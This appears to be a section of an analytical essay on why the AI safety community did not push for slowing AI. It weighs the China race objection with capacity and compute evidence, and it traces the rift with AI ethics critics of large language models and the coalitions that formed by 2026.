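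Players may also disagree about the danger or hide their progress. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance. The firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. Keeping to a slower pace is harder for them when capabilities are hidden.

Real people may not play as the theory predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players took more unsafe options when they fell behind. This might support the leader slowing first, because a rival that can keep up has less reason to take risks. But the finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the experiment tested only risks to the player, not a catastrophe for everyone.

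The models also treat each company or country as a single player. Grace pointed out in Time in May 2023 that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune. A race can therefore benefit the people running it while harming everyone else. In that case outsiders have good reason to demand a slowdown, even if no company would choose one.

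Grace (2026) argued in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race when racing does not serve them, so the behaviour of AI companies does not prove that they are in an arms race, though people often cite it as proof. She imagined cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. The cities do not know whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, and their hurry is not evidence of either.

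Some people in the community understood well before 2022 that whether slowing first is a mistake depends on how dangerous AI is. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *On the Long-term Importance of Current AI Policy* (2020), Jared Brown, the institute's adviser on government affairs, said that the case for racing largely depends on "the level of risk you assign to unaligned AI". He thought the incentives would change if both sides realized they could both lose. The other guest, Nicolas Moës of the think tank The Future Society, thought a trusted institution could end a race by getting credible commitments from both sides and enforcing them.

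On this view, warning people about AI could weaken the race, because a player who learns that winning may kill him has less reason to compete. In the unilateral disarmament argument, the players' beliefs are fixed. The argument was also most persuasive if the danger was assumed to be low, yet many of the people who used it to explain their silence thought the danger was high.

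## How strong was the China objection?

The China objection is that a slowdown in the United States or Europe would let China take the lead. Scott Alexander called China the biggest problem because an American law could stop Facebook from overtaking a slower OpenAI but could not stop a Chinese company. The objection depends on three claims: that China was close behind, that it would not slow down too, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one. A country with a ten-year lead, for example, could use some of that time for safety work without losing the lead, and a slowdown that both countries joined would not give either one the lead.

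### How people used the objection

In 2017 and 2018 the community's policy researchers warned about a race between countries, but they did not argue that China was about to win one. Allan Dafoe, a Yale political scientist who also worked with FHI, spoke at an effective altruism conference in Boston in 2017. He discussed a conjecture that developers could probably make AI safe if they had enough time to test it, but almost certainly could not if they rushed. That made it important to prevent a race, and he warned that countries were racing as well as companies. He mentioned China as a country building its own "national champion".

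An audience member asked whether a 5% chance of extinction meant that people should not build advanced AI at all, and whether the whole world could agree not to. Dafoe answered that AI might cure diseases such as Alzheimer's, and that even if someone thought the risks outweighed the benefits, stopping AI progress was "politically infeasible". He said he could talk a lot more about this, but he stopped there without mentioning China.

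By 2022 people were stating the objection more bluntly. Alexander gave an example with made-up dates, in which China builds superintelligence in 2048, eight years after OpenAI would have. He expected the Chinese government to press on because AI would strengthen its surveillance state and beating America would bring national pride. Grace summarised the worry as one about both competence and values, since if people elsewhere went faster, their skill would determine whether the world survived and their values would shape what came next. She also described a feeling that some countries are "large, scary, and hard to talk to".

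Some people who heard the objection did not know the arguments for it. On the EA Forum, a user called DMMF asked for arguments that China was very likely to develop AGI even if Western organisations stopped, since so many people assumed it would. The person who replied had constantly seen the claim on social media and shared the doubt.

### Was China close behind?

The best evidence that China might catch up was its ambition. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan set a target for the core AI industry to produce 150 billion yuan a year by 2020, about ten times its output in 2017, and 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) by 2030. Two professors who had advised on the plan said that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, had been a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials.

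The most careful assessment of China's actual position came from inside the community. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China’s AI Dream*, wrote for FHI's Centre for the Governance of AI, and thanked Dafoe, Miles Brundage and Helen Toner for comments. He listed "China is winning the AI arms race" among the myths he wanted to correct. To test it, he estimated each country's share of the world's total capacity in four areas and took the average:

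| Area | What Ding measured | China (%) | United States (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip production; funding for makers of one kind of AI chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Industry | Number of AI companies; two measures of investment | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Average | | 17 | 33 |

By this index China had about half of America's capacity. Some people thought China's huge supply of data would make up for its other weaknesses, so Ding checked how important data would have to be. If data counts *w* times as much as each of the other areas, the two countries draw level when

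20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6,

which gives a *w* of about 5.2. Ding put it more cautiously, as over four times. Phone users were also a crude measure of data, and a poor guide to the language models that followed, which learned largely from text that anyone could collect from the internet.

Hardware turned out to matter much more than an equal weighting suggests, because the systems that impressed people after 2018 needed enormous computing power. The United States led in hardware by about eight to one. China depended particularly on foreign graphics processors, the best chips for training AI. Four of the ten largest American chip makers specialised in them, and none of the ten largest Chinese ones did. Ding thought catching up in hardware might take a long time, "if it happens at all".

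His report also contained evidence for the other side. Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2017, up from about 11% the year before, and Chinese researchers could quickly replicate the most advanced algorithms developed anywhere. Their ability to copy made it hard for the United States to leave China behind. But an American slowdown would also have given them less to copy, so it would probably have slowed China somewhat even without an agreement.

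The large Chinese language models of 2021 and 2022 fit this picture. Huawei announced a model with up to 200 billion parameters in April 2021, eleven months after GPT-3. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence followed in June with Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion, ten times as many as GPT-3. That number made Wu Dao sound more powerful than it was, because it used only some of its parameters on any one input. In August 2022 researchers at Tsinghua University released a 130-billion-parameter model that rivalled GPT-3 on several English tests. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 the same month. The Tsinghua researchers had trained their model on chips from Nvidia, an American company. Huawei had designed its own chips, but a Taiwanese company had manufactured them. In October 2022 the American government restricted sales of the best AI chips to China.

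By the end of 2022, China was probably one to two years behind the United States in AI, or somewhat more, and it relied on hardware that other countries could withhold. That gap made a five-year halt by the United States alone look risky, but it didn't rule out a delay of several months or rules that slowed American companies slightly.

### Would China have refused to slow down?

The claim that China would carry on regardless had less evidence. The 2017 plan shows that the government wanted a large AI industry, but Ding concluded that its main immediate motive was economic growth. A government that wants growth may still object to a kind of AI it considers dangerous. The plan also scheduled safety measures, with China's first AI laws, ethical norms and ways of assessing and controlling AI security due by 2025 and a more comprehensive system by 2030.

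Few people in China were part of the Western discussion about AI safety. Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, was the only one of more than 150 people at the 2017 Asilomar conference who worked for a Chinese institution. Three of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed the Future of Life Institute's letter against autonomous weapons were based at Chinese institutions, all at one university in Hong Kong. The low numbers may be due more to whom the organisers knew than to what Chinese researchers believed.

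Ding found a wider range of opinion in Chinese sources. A 2017 book co-written by the research institute of the technology company Tencent discussed the Asilomar principles in detail and called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. Speakers at its launch seminar had much the same argument that Americans were having. The dean of Tsinghua's law school argued that people should embrace AI rather than worry about it excessively, while the head of a Beijing legal institute wanted scholars to deal with the problems in advance.

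On the Future of Life Institute podcast in February 2020, Nicolas Moës said there was some awareness of AI safety in China. He took an article urging the US and China to "future proof" AI together as a sign that some current or former officials wanted to talk. His organisation had held a US–China meeting on AI in June 2018 and had little difficulty attracting guests, but he thought rising tension had since made this harder.

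Grace pointed out that countries had largely avoided human cloning and genetic modification without any explicit agreement, although these technologies might have made them more competitive. China also enforced restraint in this field, imprisoning a scientist there who had edited the genes of babies.

*My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, an April 2023 post by someone who identifies with Chinese scientists, is much more sceptical. It argues that Chinese researchers have learned which phrases get their papers published in the West, so mentioning safety in a paper does not show that Chinese intellectuals take the subject seriously. The writer looked through China's AI safety forums and found mostly expatriates and people living abroad, repeating or translating Western ideas. The post also insists that China wants to win. This is one person's impression, but it is a good reason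 not to read too much into a chapter from Tencent or a target in a government plan.

Neither side had evidence of what China would do if the United States proposed a mutual slowdown, because the United States had not proposed one. Grace answered the objection by supposing that the American government wanted to pass laws to reduce the risk from AI, and held back only because China would then "barge ahead". In that case, Grace reasoned, China would be well placed to solve the problem, because it could propose slowing down together and the United States would agree. Grace suggested that somebody might be able to explain this to the relevant people in China.

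Grace's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks China is the only obstacle to slowing AI down. But in 2022 the American government also showed no sign of wanting a slowdown, and Chinese officials could have raised the same objection about America. The argument does show that the objection was a reason to talk to China, although people were using it to end discussion of a slowdown.

Grace also thought that Americans treated Asia as more alien than it was. She had just written to about a thousand machine learning researchers there, perhaps a hundred of whom had replied, and found it "a lot like interacting with people in the US". A 10% reply rate from researchers is weak evidence about the Chinese leaders who make the decisions, but it does show that people in the community could contact well-informed Chinese experts by email. Grace added that if AI was likely to destroy the world, the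 Chinese government had as much reason as anyone to avoid it, so a warning would be in its own interest. She suspected that people expected an enemy to keep believing something false because the belief would help it to race.

Alexander thought that an agreement with China sounded extremely hard, but when he said so to people who worked on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment. He conceded the point. The comparison is awkward for anyone who spent years on alignment while dismissing diplomacy as hopeless. It doesn't show that a treaty was feasible, since both could be nearly impossible. A treaty also wouldn't replace alignment research, because its main benefit would be more time to do it.

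Dafoe had already set out what would make an agreement likelier. His research agenda of August 2018, the Future of Humanity Institute's *AI Governance*, suggests that countries are more likely to cooperate on advanced AI when:

- they see great danger in failing to agree, or great gains from agreeing
- they already trust each other
- they agree on what compliance would consist of
- each can check quickly and easily that the other is complying
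- being cheated would not be disastrous
- neither has much to gain by cheating.

Dafoe thought AI compared badly with other fields on the last four. It might compare well on the first if both sides came to see unrestricted racing as an existential risk. It also did fairly well on trust, since in 2018 relations between China and the West were "relatively cooperative" by the standards of earlier arms races. Relations worsened over the next four years, and the chip restrictions of 2022 made them worse still. The community would therefore have found it easier to encourage talks between the two sides in 2018 than in 2022.

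### Would a Chinese lead have been worse?

This claim can mean that China would be more careless, or that it would use a safe and powerful AI for worse ends.

There was good evidence for concern about how China would use AI. Ding reported that the State Council expected AI to play an "irreplaceable" role in keeping society stable. The Ministry of Public Security was reportedly building the world's largest facial recognition database and testing extensive surveillance in Xinjiang. Ding thought China might provide a model of "robust authoritarianism" that would attract other governments. Anyone who expected advanced AI to give its owner lasting control over the world had good reason not to want the Chinese Communist Party to own it.

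How much this should count depends on how likely AI is to kill everyone, whoever builds it. Take Alexander's eight-year gap, and Nick Beckstead's illustration in which 20 more years of research would halve the risk. Waiting eight years then reduces the risk to about 76% of its original level. Assume that Chinese developers are as careful as American ones, and give an American-led future a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. If *p* is the chance that the earlier American system causes extinction, letting China go first is better when a Chinese-led future is worth more than

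(1 − *p*) / (1 − 0.76*p*).

With a 10% risk, a Chinese-led future would have to be at least 97% as good as an American-led one, and few people in the community would have accepted that. With a 50% risk the figure is 81%, and with a 90% risk it is just under a third. The dates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Fear of a Chinese lead was a reasonable argument for people who thought AI was fairly safe, but a much weaker one for those who expected it to kill everyone.

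There was little evidence that China would be more careless. The best-known American laboratories had safety teams, and Alexander could reasonably prefer OpenAI to a Chinese company he knew nothing about, but not knowing about Chinese companies is not evidence that they are reckless. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on years of running Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about competition over advanced AI. Players generally portrayed China as at least as diligent about safety as the United States, and AI companies as less responsible than either government. When China "won", players had often reduced the safety risks as far as possible. The researchers, who live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, became more willing over time to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement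 protected the autonomy of Western states. They considered it far better than a global catastrophe.

Players' choices are evidence of what they believe about China, not of how China would behave. But they had to think through a race in detail, and many did not end up assuming that China would be the reckless one.

### Warnings about talk of a race

Some researchers thought the objection might help bring about the race it described. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking as if there were one. They considered how both could lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. The paper shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI and ethics. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) took up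 their argument, but added that in practice a race had "long since established itself".

In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, Moës described one way that talk of an AI race could become self-fulfilling. If each side believes in the race, each wants its own technology to become the global standard, and their technologies gradually diverge. The two economies then depend on each other less, so open conflict would do them less harm. Moës knew people on both sides who found the race story silly, and he thought the media and industry kept it going. But he also thought parts of the competition were rational, and that companies would race on raw capabilities even if they shared their safety research.

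Ding found evidence that China used American AI strategy in particular as a reference point, and he thought it a reasonable hypothesis that the United States could influence China's approach. If so, American talk of winning may have encouraged China to compete, and American caution might have encouraged caution. But the evidence for such an effect is thin. The Chinese officials who had their "Sputnik moment" were reacting to AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that would have been just as impressive if Americans had talked about AI differently.

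The race story has since become a standard argument against regulating AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said that America would beat China through innovation, not by imposing "European-style regulations" on developers. The International Center for Law & Economics reports Vice President JD Vance's concern that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The biggest technology companies have an obvious interest in promoting the race, and according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, they do so in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings.

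Some critics go further and deny that China is in the race. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the contest for global dominance as largely a fiction that began in the West, and argues that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to join if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

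People in the safety community who raised the China objection in private were seldom trying to protect a company's profits. But those who told colleagues that slowing down was pointless because of China were spreading the same claim as people who did have that motive, often with no more evidence.

### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

Alexander returned to the subject in late 2025 in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimated that America had ten times as much computing power as China, which gave it a lead of about one to two years. He thought the safety laws then under discussion would add perhaps 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model, reducing America's advantage from tenfold to about 9.8-fold. Selling China advanced American chips could reduce it to about twofold. He concluded that anyone seriously worried about losing to China should care much more about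 chip exports than about safety rules.

This convincingly answers people who cite China to oppose modest regulation, but it does not justify a unilateral halt, because a year-long halt could use up a one-year lead. Alexander noted that most people who want a pause want one that China joins.

Alexander also cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power the United States and China would each add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if no chips were smuggled, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Yet the best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones. Methods spread quickly, and *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reports that Chinese companies trained their best-known models mainly on American chips that they had stockpiled or smuggled. China therefore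 looks weaker than the objection assumes if one counts chips, but stronger if one compares models. These comparisons help show how close behind China is, but they don't show whether it would slow down or use a lead badly.

China's diplomacy suggests that it is willing to discuss international rules on AI. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. But neither step commits China to slowing AI development, and Li's proposal was at least as much about spreading AI to more countries as about restraining it.

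According to Alexander, Chinese strategists expect to stay a year or two behind in models and hope to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner than America does. He thinks they can accept being behind because, with a few exceptions, they do not believe in superintelligence. If he is right, China has not been racing to build the superintelligence that the safety community fears. But its leaders would also see little point in a treaty against it until somebody persuaded them that it was possible and dangerous.

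## Why did the safety community stay apart from AI ethics critics of large language models?

By 2021 several well-known AI ethics researchers were publicly arguing against building ever larger AI models. They were concerned with present harms, such as bias, labour abuses and the concentration of power, rather than extinction. Grace later suggested that outsiders could campaign for a slowdown without damaging the safety community's friendships with AI researchers. The ethics critics were such outsiders, and they objected to the same rapid growth of language models that alarmed many safety researchers. Yet the two groups did not join forces, and by 2022 many people on each side disliked the other.

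### The argument against ever larger models

In March 2021, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues) asked how big is too big for a language model, a system that learns to predict text. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru had until recently co-led Google's ethical AI team. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. The company's Switch-C, which followed a little over two years later, had 1.57 trillion parameters, more than 4,000 times as many, and was trained on 745 gigabytes.

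Some of their objections were environmental. An earlier study by Emma Strubell and colleagues had estimated that training one translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That figure is less typical than it sounds, because it includes an automated search through many possible designs. Strubell's estimate for a version of BERT was about 0.65 tonnes (1,438 pounds), less than 1/400 as much, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). The argument about who bears the harm is stronger. Bender and colleagues asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which rising seas may cover by 2100, to suffer the environmental effects of English-language models when nobody was building similar ones for their own language, Dhivehi.

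The critics also thought that a very large dataset would not represent everyone. OpenAI took GPT-2's training text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered a huge collection of web pages for those most like the pages used to train GPT-2. The makers of another dataset threw out every page containing any of about 400 banned words. This removed pornography and some hate speech, but probably also pages that gay and transgender people had written for each other.

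Bender and colleagues used the term "documentation debt" for datasets that were undocumented and too large to document afterwards. They recommended budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting only as much text as that budget would cover.

The "parrots" of the title are language models, which Bender and colleagues argued string words together according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". But people who read fluent text assume somebody meant it, they argued. Israeli police once arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". More fluent software could make such mistakes harder to notice, and extremists could use it to fill a recruitment forum with posts from imaginary supporters.

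"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also questioned whether high test scores brought researchers any closer to machines that understand language. Larger models have since become far more capable, which counts against the suspicion that scaling was a dead end but does not weaken the objections about undocumented data or who is harmed.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" made a fairly mild call for restraint. It asked researchers to weigh the costs before starting a project, to imagine that the project had failed and work out why, and to consider whether anyone needed larger models at all. It urged the field to back off from "the path of ever larger LMs", but it set no maximum size and did not call for a ban. Its strictest recommendation was to collect no more training data than could be documented. Like Grace's proposal to halt a category of work until it is safe, this made a safeguard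 a condition of going ahead. A company that followed it probably could not have trained GPT-3 on 570 gigabytes of text, most of it from the web.

### Gebru's departure from Google

On 2 December 2020, three months before the paper came out, Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had forced her out. Fortune (2020) reported that Google had asked her to withdraw the paper, and according to Time she refused to take her name off it.

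Google and Gebru disagree about whether she resigned or was dismissed. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" and ignored recent work on saving energy and reducing bias. He wrote that Gebru had said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions, and that Google had accepted her resignation. Gebru said that she had asked to negotiate a leaving date after her holiday, and that her managers had instead dismissed her immediately over a message they considered "inconsistent with the duties of a manager".

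Dean's complaint about missing research is hard to assess from outside, but the draft had 128 references. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that Google had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Four of the draft's six authors worked at Google. The published version has four authors, one listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, later acknowledged the paper under her real name.

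Safety researchers who worried about losing their positions in the labs could cite this case. Whichever account is right, Google let a leading ethics researcher go during a dispute over a paper that criticised the kind of model its search engine relied on. An AI company would apparently accept a good deal of embarrassment to avoid having its name on such criticism.

The reaction among Google's staff, however, is some evidence against the theory that criticising AI development would turn researchers hostile. More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest. Many signatories may have cared more about how Google had treated Gebru than about the size of language models, and not all of them worked on AI. But she had publicly challenged her own field's most fashionable line of research and still had plenty of support within it.

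### Why the two groups kept their distance

In *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Vox, August 2022), Piper wrote that people in AI ethics worried about privacy and biased systems, such as one that refuses women a credit limit it would grant to equally qualified men, while people in alignment worried about losing control of more powerful systems. She thought the two camps were often working on similar problems, but wrote that they "sometimes stridently dislike each other" (reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project, *What future dangers might artificial intelligence introduce*, 2022).

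Three months later the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year of safety research at OpenAI, went further and told an audience in Texas that the two communities "despise each other". Only months before, he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. Häggström (2024) considers the remark exaggerated, but truer than one might wish.

Much of the hostility came from a disagreement about where larger models would lead. Many safety researchers saw GPT-3 as a sign that scale alone might produce AGI, whose dangers would make a biased chatbot a minor problem by comparison. Bender and her co-authors thought a larger model would still only repeat patterns in language without understanding them. If so, fear of superintelligence was a fantasy that drew attention away from people AI was already hurting. Each group therefore thought the other was distracting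 the public, even though both had reasons to want the largest models delayed.

Piper contrasted this with climate science, where people who study today's warming don't usually condemn those who study its long-term effects. An EA Forum post that shares her article's title, *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, suggests climate change is easier because it has known solutions, while AI has none and its possible outcomes are unbounded. A simpler difference is that cutting emissions helps with both this summer's heatwave and the worst case in 2100, whereas removing bias from a credit-scoring system does little to prevent extinction.

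The groups also had different institutions. *Stochastic Parrots* appeared at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, while safety researchers mostly argued on their own forums. Both groups depended on technology money. Safety research relied on a few technology fortunes, and many leading AI ethics experts worked for large technology companies, but after her time at Google, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to do such work outside the industry. The groups also used different vocabularies. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) observed that one faction spoke of safety, another of ethics or integrity, and others of security or economics.

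Gebru objected to the safety community's beliefs as well as its donors. In November 2022 she published an essay in Wired, "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". At an event mentioned in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, she said she was mainly interested in "the eugenics angle of the whole AGI movement". This was a much more serious charge than having the wrong priorities. Even a safety researcher who agreed with everything she had written about training data would have hesitated to propose a joint campaign after hearing it.

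Safety researchers also had political worries. Race, gender and offensive speech were already divisive in the United States, and partnering with critics of bias could have made AI risk look like a left-wing cause. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article from spring 2026, describes a field that had preferred to work quietly, partly because it feared that public and political attention might set off a race to superintelligence. But there is little evidence from before 2022 that polarisation kept safety researchers away from the ethics critics in particular. Dislike and disagreement about AGI are better documented as reasons.

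### Did talk of extinction help the companies?

The critics also suspected that warnings about extinction served the companies building AI. Saying that a product might be powerful enough to end the world makes it sound like a good investment. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, list the existential risk narrative's value to companies as one complication in the dispute. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, add that exaggerating what these systems can do makes people trust them too much and shifts responsibility from the builders to the machines.

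This argument has some merit, but not all companies welcomed the warnings; Zuckerberg dismissed them. It would also be odd for a company to promote its products by asking governments to stop it from making them.

That last point helps the safety community only if its members were asking for a halt, and before 2022 hardly any were. They said AI might kill everyone, while some of them funded or worked at the leading labs. Someone in 2021 who already distrusted technology companies could reasonably have wondered what the warnings were for. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher, made a similar point in a 2024 survey of 17 prominent people in the field, quoted in Transformer. If people "super concerned about climate change" had founded the three biggest oil companies, he said, "you might think that something was going wrong". The community's silence about slowing AI therefore probably made the rift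 worse.

### Attempts at a bridge

Some researchers tried to bring the two sides together well before Piper's article. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had earlier warned about talk of an AI race, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that it was a mistake to divide concerns about AI into near-term and long-term, and that researchers should pay more attention to the connections between them.

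Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone took the division apart in 2020. They thought that "near-term" and "long-term" ran together four separate choices:

- whether to study existing AI systems or much more advanced ones
- whether to study immediate effects or effects far in the future
- whether to study well-understood problems or speculative ones
- whether to study problems of every size or only extreme ones.

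Researchers who study existing technology can still focus on its long-term effects. For example, someone might study how today's recommendation systems could damage democracy over several decades. People could also have different concerns about language models in 2021, with one worrying about the prejudices the models repeated and another about what later models might do.

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement" on AI policy, an idea from legal theory in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Researchers from both camps could work together on selected policies and keep their separate views about what mattered most.

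This would have suited a campaign against ever larger models very well. One side could have supported limits because of bias and emissions, and the other because of extinction, without either having to convert the other. But none of the three papers called for slowing AI down. Several of their authors worked at or near the Cambridge and Oxford centres that studied existential risk, so they were not neutral mediators, and clarifying the disagreement could not do much to reduce the two sides' contempt for each other.

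### What an alliance could have asked for

In his 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander briefly imagined a wider alliance. He expected things to "get really crazy" some time before AI became an existential risk, so that a growing number of people would want something done. Safety advocates might then join a coalition with supporters of algorithmic fairness, conservatives who disliked technology, trade unions, and civil libertarians who opposed surveillance. He also noted that privacy advocates were already asking who owned the data that companies trained on. Rules about data might slow AI without anyone attacking the companies directly.

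Alexander's coalition was something for later, but the ethics critics already had proposals in 2021 and added more in 2023. Not all of them would have slowed AI:

| Proposal | The critics' reason | Probable effect on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Collect only as much training data as people can document | Nobody can answer for biases in data that nobody has examined | Slower, because the largest models needed more text than people could check |
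| Put more weight on energy efficiency | Emissions, and costs that exclude poorer researchers | Unclear, because a company could spend the savings on a more capable model |
| Disclose training data and model designs | Public accountability | Possibly faster, because rivals could copy the designs |
| Make companies answer for what their systems produce | Companies profit while other people bear the harm | Slower releases, but not necessarily slower training |

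The proposal to disclose model designs conflicted with Alexander and Yudkowsky's case for secrecy, so an alliance would have had to leave disclosure out. The rule on documenting data was a much better basis for an alliance, since it would have limited the largest models whatever anyone believed about superintelligence.

A different objection, to the quality of the arguments, came from a LessWrong user who reviewed Grace's essay about a year after it came out. The reviewer credited the essay with a large shift in strategy, but thought technological progress had been the main cause of humanity's success, so people should need very strong reasons to stop any technology. The arguments that were winning support for slowing AI were about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and damage to traditional romance, and the reviewer thought anyone who accepted them consistently would have to oppose a large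 share of all technology. The reviewer still thought alliances were probably a good idea, but found it hard to be in one without starting to confuse the allies' beliefs with their own.

This is a fair warning about arguments based on jobs, because almost every useful machine replaces some work, but it applies less well to *Stochastic Parrots*. The paper's energy argument applies to much besides AI, but its objection to training on unexamined text is specific to one way of building AI. An alliance also requires less agreement than the reviewer feared. People who oppose a new airport because of noise can march with people who oppose it because of emissions, usually without changing their minds about noise. An alliance is riskier for a small community that prides itself on careful reasoning, because it might begin to repeat whatever arguments worked best.

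### The critics' response to the 2023 letter

When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on the largest models in March 2023, its letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*. Gebru and her colleagues, who wrote the paper, rejected the letter within days. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, and pointed out that they had made similar proposals in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. They wrote that the letter did not address the exploitation of workers, the taking of data to build profitable products, the spread of synthetic media or the concentration of power in a few hands.

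The critics wanted regulation. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to be accountable for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for the people AI affected most, including artists, gig workers, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. They blamed the race to build larger models on the profit motive and objected to the idea that society's only choice was "how fast to run".

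Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4. She also complained that the letter promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

The letter was a public request to stop building larger models, and the people who had questioned larger models in 2021 rejected it, mainly because of who was asking and why. This is good evidence that an alliance would have been difficult, but it doesn't prove that one was impossible, because the critics were responding to a text that already included the phrase "powerful digital minds". A joint demand for documented training data, which neither side would have had to justify in the other's terms, might have gone better in 2021,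 before Gebru's essay in Wired and the argument over the letter.

### Coalitions in 2025 and 2026

The alliances that eventually formed extended beyond safety and ethics researchers to include some conservatives. At the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, nearly all the speakers who discussed AI were deeply suspicious of the technology industry. Michael Toscano, who directs a conservative programme on families and technology, wanted to learn from trade unions. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who also belongs to the wider AI safety community, called AI developers "traitors to our nation".

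In the comments on *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, a LessWrong post about the conference, Miller urged readers to work with these conservatives because they had influence in Washington. A commenter called dr_s doubted that they would be dependable allies and would have trusted the Catholic Church more. Many of them, dr_s argued, were complaining that AI systems had liberal opinions, and a company could satisfy them by building one with conservative opinions. dr_s also thought the movement was so loyal to Donald Trump that many of its members might stop opposing AI if he came out in favour of it.

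Advocates of a slowdown could judge a potential ally by whether companies could resolve the ally's complaint without slowing down. Some complaints about bias could be resolved that way, because developers can train a model to avoid offensive answers and then build a larger one. Objections to undocumented data and concentrated power are harder to resolve without slowing down.

In a related discussion, one participant thought that fairness researchers shared more of the safety community's goals than conservatives did, including support for technical safety work. Another replied that all he needed from an ally was support for not building AGI. The first answered that nationalists would not support the international controls that a halt would require. They disagreed partly about what an alliance was for, since getting a treaty with China requires different allies than stopping a single American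 law.

By March 2026 a coalition much like Alexander's existed. Signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America and the campaign group Pause AI. The Future of Life Institute also signed the declaration and announced it in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026). Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's co-founders, helped start the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations on four continents.

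Some people in the safety community fear that existential risk will get lost in a coalition with other critics of AI. According to Transformer, the commentator Anton Leicht thinks that a movement that tries to address everybody's complaints will end up dropping extinction, and that popular demands, such as a moratorium on data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and will ignore the concerns of people who stay out of politics. Respondents to a 2025 poll ranked extinction last among their worries about AI, so the safety community could hardly expect to win on that issue alone.

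The Pro-Human AI Coalition's own plans lend some support to Leicht's concern. The coalition's five areas of work include coordinating policy, designing safe and open AI systems, and creating demand for better products, but not slowing AI down. Other campaigners still explicitly call for a slowdown. In October 2026, *AISN #83* reported the launch of Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

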